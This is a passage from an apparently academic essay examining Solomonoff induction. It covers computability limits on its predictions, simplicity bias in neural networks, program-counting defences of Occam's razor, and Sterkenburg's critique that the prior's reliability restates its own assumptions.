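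Predictions are harder still to approximate. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), and a program can approximate both parts of this fraction from below. But the fraction may go up when the estimate of M(x1) rises, and it goes down when only the estimate of M(x) rises. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, we could use it to search for a number of 1s after which the predicted probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. The search would succeed because this probability approaches 1 along the sequence 111… . We would then write a 0, repeat the search from there, write another 0, and so on. The result would be a computable sequence in which M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often. But on every computable sequence, the probability M gives the correct bit converges to 1, so the procedure can't exist. A program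 can still produce estimates that converge to M's prediction, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. For any computable method of prediction, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the method gives the lower probability (0 if they are equal). This sequence is computable, but the method never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. If the method always gives both bits probability 1/2, for instance, the sequence is all zeros. No computable method can therefore learn every computable sequence.

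### The gold standard and Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff answered that his prior, though uncomputable, could still be a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. For example, one can limit each program's running time and raise the limit as computers improve. Removing the limit gives the original definition.

Sterkenburg doubts that the Solomonoff prior gives much guidance as a standard for computable methods to approximate. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine and a time limit for which that method counts as an approximation to the prior, so the standard excludes no computable method until someone has chosen a machine. The prior was attractive because it can learn every computable sequence, but by Putnam's argument, every computable approximation will fail to learn at least one.

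Neth turns this into a dilemma. Proponents answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, and the objection that it is uncomputable by appealing to approximation. Convergence requires that the priors agree on which events have probability zero. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, since each bit of that sequence at least halves its probability. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case they are not guaranteed to converge. A theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that the other excludes, it also gives positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

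One reply is to accept only approximations that exclude the same events, but they would then all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, and the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another reply is that a reasoner's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and the approximations are only tools for estimating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have an uncomputable prior, since it can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one. Particular approximations may still converge, as two that exclude the same events do, but the dilemma shows that convergence can't justify ignoring the choice of machine once we replace the ideal prior with a usable approximation.

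### Simplicity on computable maps

Researchers have also looked for something like the coding theorem in ordinary computable systems, using the length of a compressed description in place of K. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven binary inputs and return one binary output, which gives 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity by applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts repeated patterns as simple, to its list of 128 outputs.

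With a narrow spread of random parameters, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is its measured complexity. The number of functions with complexity K̃ grows roughly as 2^K̃, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. With a spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still around 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, and the network mostly produced complex ones.

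Mingard and colleagues then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data, and choosing one at random did no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias toward simple functions made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both did badly on very complex targets. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs similarly made more errors when the initial spread was wider.

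The experiment varied the preference for simplicity while keeping the architecture the same, so it is good evidence that this preference helps on simple targets, but weaker evidence for the Solomonoff prior. All three learners would do equally badly on average over all possible targets, so their success depends on the data being simple in the relevant sense. Sterkenburg adds that every predictor favours short descriptions under some method of description, and so regards the result as the discovery of one particular bias. But other complexity measures gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on the Lempel-Ziv measure alone.

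Simple outputs can also be improbable. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, examined four systems: a finite-state transducer (a basic computer with very limited memory), World Bank economic time series, predicted folds of random RNA sequences, and polynomial curves with random coefficients. In all four, complex outputs had low probability, but many simple outputs were also far less probable than their complexity suggested. They also took 10,000 pairs of outputs and guessed that the simpler output in each pair was more probable, a test in which random guessing would be right half the time.

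| System | Correct, pairs drawn by probability | Correct, pairs drawn evenly from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state transducer | 79% | 63% |
| Time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folds | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for every system except the transducer, because the samples missed many rare outputs.

The easy half of the coding theorem doesn't apply to these systems, because it requires a machine that can run the shortest program for every string, which a restricted system may be unable to do. A simple output can therefore be rare, even in a simple system. The hard half still applies, because its proof doesn't require the probabilities to come from a universal machine, so a simple system can't make a very complex output common.

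Equally simple strings can have very different probabilities. If a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.9, sixteen heads in a row have a probability of about 0.19, and sixteen tails have a probability of 10^(−16). In the World Bank data, where each bit records whether a value is above the series' average, a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times as common as an equally simple string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle. Steady growth produces the first pattern, while the second requires a sudden collapse and recovery.

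Alaskandarani and Dingle consider this a more serious problem for applications than the choice of machine, because it doesn't diminish as outputs become more complex. They argue that most natural processes resemble their four systems more than they resemble a universal machine running random programs. If so, simplicity is still evidence that an outcome is probable, but much weaker evidence than the coding theorem suggests.

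## Whether the theorem justifies Occam's razor or restates it

Choosing a program's bits by coin flips already makes shorter programs more probable, and the coding theorem only extends this preference from programs to their outputs. It doesn't explain why shorter programs should be more probable, so critics charge that the argument assumes the preference for simplicity it is meant to justify.

Proponents answer that coin flips are impartial because they treat every endless stream of bits alike. Leuenberger, who defends the razor, thinks this answer is too weak. A 3-bit program is more probable than a 6-bit one only because more streams begin with it, and those streams differ only in bits that U never reads. If programs are the hypotheses, indifference should arguably apply to programs, which would make a 3-bit program and a 6-bit program equally probable.

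Leuenberger denies that long programs are numerous enough to make up for their low individual weights. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the combined weight of all programs longer than n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows.

### Counting programs of a single length

Since infinitely many programs cannot all be equally probable, Leuenberger considers only the programs of exactly n bits, for some large n, and gives each of them one vote. Shorter programs have no vote at all. He proves that the number of n-bit programs that print x is

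2^(n − K(x) − K(n)),

up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. Now let a and b be two strings that begin with the same observations and continue differently. The terms n and K(n) are the same for both, so a gets about 2^(K(b) − K(a)) times as many votes as b. The prediction with the shorter program wins, even though every voter is a long program.

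To show that x gets at least this many votes, Leuenberger constructs programs that output x and pads them to n bits. Each one consists of a fixed routine r, the shortest program for x, the shortest program for n, and filler. The routine runs both programs, keeps x as the output, and uses n to work out how much filler to read, because a self-delimiting program has to determine its own end. U reads the filler, ignores it and halts after exactly n bits. The filler can be any string of n − K(x) − K(n) − |r| bits, so there are at least 2^(n − K(x) − K(n) − |r|) such programs.

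Suppose n is 10,000, K(n) is 20 and r has 100 bits. A string with a 500-bit shortest program leaves room for 9,380 bits of filler, and a string with a 530-bit shortest program leaves room for 9,350. Padding therefore gives the simpler string 2^30 times as many programs. A string of complexity 9,900 gets none this way, because the parts other than filler would take up 10,020 bits. The bound holds only if n is at least K(x) + K(n) + |r|.

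Leuenberger must also show that x cannot get many more votes than this. He uses a rule for the complexity of pairs, whose proof relies on the coding theorem, but the general form of the theorem also gives the result directly. If we choose a program by coin flips and record its output and length, the probability of getting the pair (x, n) is the number of n-bit programs for x, multiplied by 2^(−n). A program can approximate these probabilities from below, so the theorem implies that if x gets N votes, some program of about n − log2 N bits prints the pair. If n contains no information about x, any program for the pair needs about K(x) + K(n) bits. N therefore cannot exceed 2^(n − K(x) − K(n)) by more than a constant factor.

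The number n must contain no information about x, because a large number can encode a message. If the binary digits of n spell out b, a program of length n can use a short routine to recover b from its own length, and b gets far more votes than its complexity warrants. Leuenberger excludes such values of n as unfair.

### Padded copies and unknown constants

Leuenberger objected that bit streams differ only in bits with no effect. But in the example above, his own voters include 2^9,380 copies of one 500-bit program, and these also differ only in bits with no effect. U does read the filler, so each copy is formally a separate program, but the filler contributes no more to the calculation than the unread bits did. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* raises the same problem for Rathmanner and Hutter's padding argument. They see no reason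 to count programs with dummy padding as real programs, and point out that a modern compiler will usually reject a program with junk at the end.

Removing the duplicates is hard because it requires deciding which variants are the same model. Another commenter notes that the law "force equals mass times acceleration" has an immense number of pointless variants, such as one that also multiplies by (0.1 + 0.9). The strictest rule would treat two programs as one model whenever they print the same output. Every string would then get equal weight, which is the indifference over outputs that rules out learning. Indifference alone does not determine how finely to divide the models, and the preference for simplicity appears when we divide them by the text of their programs.

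The unknown constant factor is another problem. Leuenberger expects the constants to be hundreds of bits, so if K(b) is only 30 bits larger than K(a), the theorem doesn't establish which string gets more votes. He argues that the constants cancel because we don't know how far each count departs from the formula, and he thinks it would be unfair to assume different probabilities for the departures of a and b. If the probabilities are the same, the expected number of votes for a is about 2^30 times that for b.

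This adds another indifference assumption, this time about fixed mathematical quantities that nobody has calculated. It also fails to give *a* the billion-to-one advantage that Leuenberger claims. He considers an example in which each count is equally likely to be 2^100 times higher or 2^100 times lower than the formula predicts. If the two departures are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that the count for *a* is too low and the count for *b* too high, which gives *b* 2^170 times as many votes as *a*. So *b*'s probability seems to be at least about 1/4, rather than one in a billion. Leuenberger replies that *b* could still be improbable, because *a* and *b* need not be the only possible predictions. But if the question is whether the next bit is 0 or 1, they are the only ones, and *b*'s probability is about 1/4.

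### Sterkenburg's reconstruction

A fair way of counting programs would still not show that simple hypotheses tend to be true. For that, proponents turn to Solomonoff's convergence theorem. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, finds the following argument in a standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi:

1. Solomonoff priors favour simplicity, since they give a higher probability to whichever next bit makes the whole sequence more compressible.
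2. Solomonoff priors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. So predictors that favour simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

A predictor is reliable for a source if its predictions converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities. "Essentially every case" means every effective source, where "effective" is Sterkenburg's word for lower semicomputable.

Sterkenburg's objection relies on a theorem proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter 2011). The theorem states that the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines are exactly the universal mixtures with lower semicomputable weights. Earlier results showed only that the two kinds of prior agree up to a constant factor. In one direction, as in Lang's construction, the opening random bits select a machine to imitate, so the prior is an average over machines. In the other direction, one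 starts with a set of weights and builds a universal machine on which random bits select each hypothesis with probability equal to its weight. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter considered the theorem a minor improvement, but Sterkenburg thinks it reveals the assumptions behind the priors.

A mixture assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the source, or at least fits the data well. For a universal mixture, the hypotheses are all the effective ones. With "favour simplicity" replaced by this description, the argument becomes:

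1. Solomonoff priors assume that the source is effective.
2. Solomonoff priors are reliable if the source is effective.
3. So predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all". The same is true of any mixture over a countable set of hypotheses. For example, a mixture of "each bit is 1 with probability 2/3" and "each bit is 1 with probability 1/3" is reliable whenever one of the two is true, but that is no reason to think these probabilities are especially common in the world.

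The representation theorem also holds without fair coins. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) shows that the input bits can come from any computable probability measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Suppose each input bit is 1 with probability 0.9. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 0.35, and a program of five 0s has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the longer program is far more probable. Yet the biased coin yields the same class of priors as the fair one, because every prior it produces on one universal machine is also the fair-coin prior of another, and vice versa. These priors can therefore also be described without tying a program's weight to its length or appealing to indifference between 0 and 1.

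A defender could claim that effective sources are simple. Sterkenburg accepts this only in the weak sense that any assumption ruling out possibilities makes the world simpler, and he thinks a stronger claim would need a new argument. Even the stronger claim would not make simplicity the cause of reliability, since a mixture over another countable set of hypotheses would be just as reliable for the sources in that set.

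A better reply is that, by the loss bound, a predictor learns simple sources sooner if its prior gives them more weight, though it then learns complex sources later. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often we encounter simple sources, and we were supposed to learn that from the razor.

### Half the weight on a million-bit hypothesis

We can test how much work simplicity does by giving a complex hypothesis a large weight. Flip a coin a million times, and let h be the hypothesis that a sequence begins with exactly these results and continues with zeros forever. On an ordinary machine, h almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, and the mixture ξ gives it a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000). Now define a new prior

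ξ'(x) = ½ · h(x) + ½ · ξ(x).

This prior, ξ', gives h more weight than all other hypotheses together, but it is still a universal mixture. Since ξ'(x) is at least half of ξ(x), ξ' loses at most one bit more than ξ in total on any string. Once an observed bit contradicts h, ξ' has lost exactly one bit more than ξ, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If h is true, ξ' loses at most one bit in total, whereas the bound for ξ is about a million bits.

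Even a weight of 1,023/1,024 on h would add at most ten bits of loss. The guarantee depends only on dominance, which a prior can have while giving a very complex hypothesis much more weight than any simple one.

The representation theorem implies that ξ' is also the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. A proponent could therefore say that ξ' does favour simplicity, as measured on a machine for which h is simple. But if we may choose the machine to fit the prior, "favours simplicity" means only that the prior gives some hypotheses more weight than others.

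### Infinitely many hypotheses

One defence of the razor doesn't depend on coin flips or on any particular machine. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 hypotheses can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Suppose we measure complexity in any way that puts only finitely many hypotheses at each level. The hypotheses that reach 1/1,000 then all lie below some level, and every hypothesis above it has a probability of less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any other positive threshold, so under any prior, each hypothesis with a positive probability is more probable than all sufficiently complex ones.

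This result is sound but much weaker than the razor, because it does not limit how complex "sufficiently complex" may be. The prior ξ' satisfies it, even though the hypothesis it weights most heavily is a million bits long. A commenter in *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* points out that one can even swap the weights within each of infinitely many pairs of programs. If each pair contains a short program and a longer one, the new prior gives more weight to the longer program in every pair.

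The result also holds for measures of complexity that have nothing to do with simplicity. If we number the hypotheses in an arbitrary order and call each one's number its complexity, hypotheses far enough down the list must still be improbable. The result also doesn't imply that complex hypotheses are improbable as a group. Leuenberger notes that even under Solomonoff's prior the expected complexity of our observations is infinite, because there are so many complex possibilities. He interprets the razor as comparing one prediction with another, and concedes that the laws of physics could be complicated.

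With finitely many hypotheses, even this weak result fails. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines that we discover an upper limit on the length of any program that could run in our universe. We could then give all the remaining programs equal weights, or favour the longest, and Solomonoff's method would still work. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the excess loss is at most about 20 bits, whichever one is true. Another participant accepts that the razor would not apply in such a universe. The first participant finds this absurd, because advice on how to reason should not depend on whether space is discrete at the smallest scales.

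### Matching every other forecaster

Sterkenburg suggests a more promising use for the prior, one that restricts the available forecasting methods but assumes nothing about the world. It seems more natural to say that any method people can design must be effective than to demand that nature produce only sequences we could calculate. We can then read the hypotheses in the mixture as competing forecasting methods, and the loss bound shows that the mixture does nearly as well as any of them on every sequence, including uncomputable ones. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) calls this universal optimality and distinguishes it from universal reliability, which is success whatever the true source.

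Suppose a forecaster with a weight of 2^(−300) loses 5,000 bits over 10,000 predictions. The mixture then loses at most 5,300 bits, whatever produced the data. This resembles the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tried to show that induction succeeds if any method does. If every forecaster does badly, the mixture may do badly too. The guarantee covers only total loss, so it does not ensure that the mixture's predictions converge to the correct ones on every sequence where some forecaster's do.

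Optimality would be a good reason to use a universal mixture, but not a reason to prefer short programs. The prior ξ' is optimal in the same sense, though its bound is one bit larger.

By 2026, Sterkenburg doubted that the Solomonoff prior achieves even this. If the possible methods are the computable ones, then by Putnam's argument a mixture of them all is not itself a possible method. The larger class of lower semicomputable semimeasures does contain its own universal mixtures, but their predictions of the next bit are not lower semicomputable. If we also admit every method whose predictions a program can approach in the limit, Putnam's argument applies again to this larger class.

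The Solomonoff prior is therefore optimal only among forecasters that derive their predictions from lower semicomputable semimeasures, and Sterkenburg sees little reason to equate these with the methods available to us. To use such a forecaster, we would have to decide when to stop improving an approximation and issue a prediction. A computable rule for stopping would make the resulting method computable and no longer universal, while a method that no computable rule could stop would be one we couldn't carry out.

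Requiring only reliability, and not computability, does not favour the Solomonoff prior either. A mixture of all computable probability measures is also uncomputable, but it converges for every computable source and its probabilities add up to one. This mixture rests on the assumption that a computable measure generates the data, which Sterkenburg finds more natural than assuming that a lower semicomputable semimeasure does.
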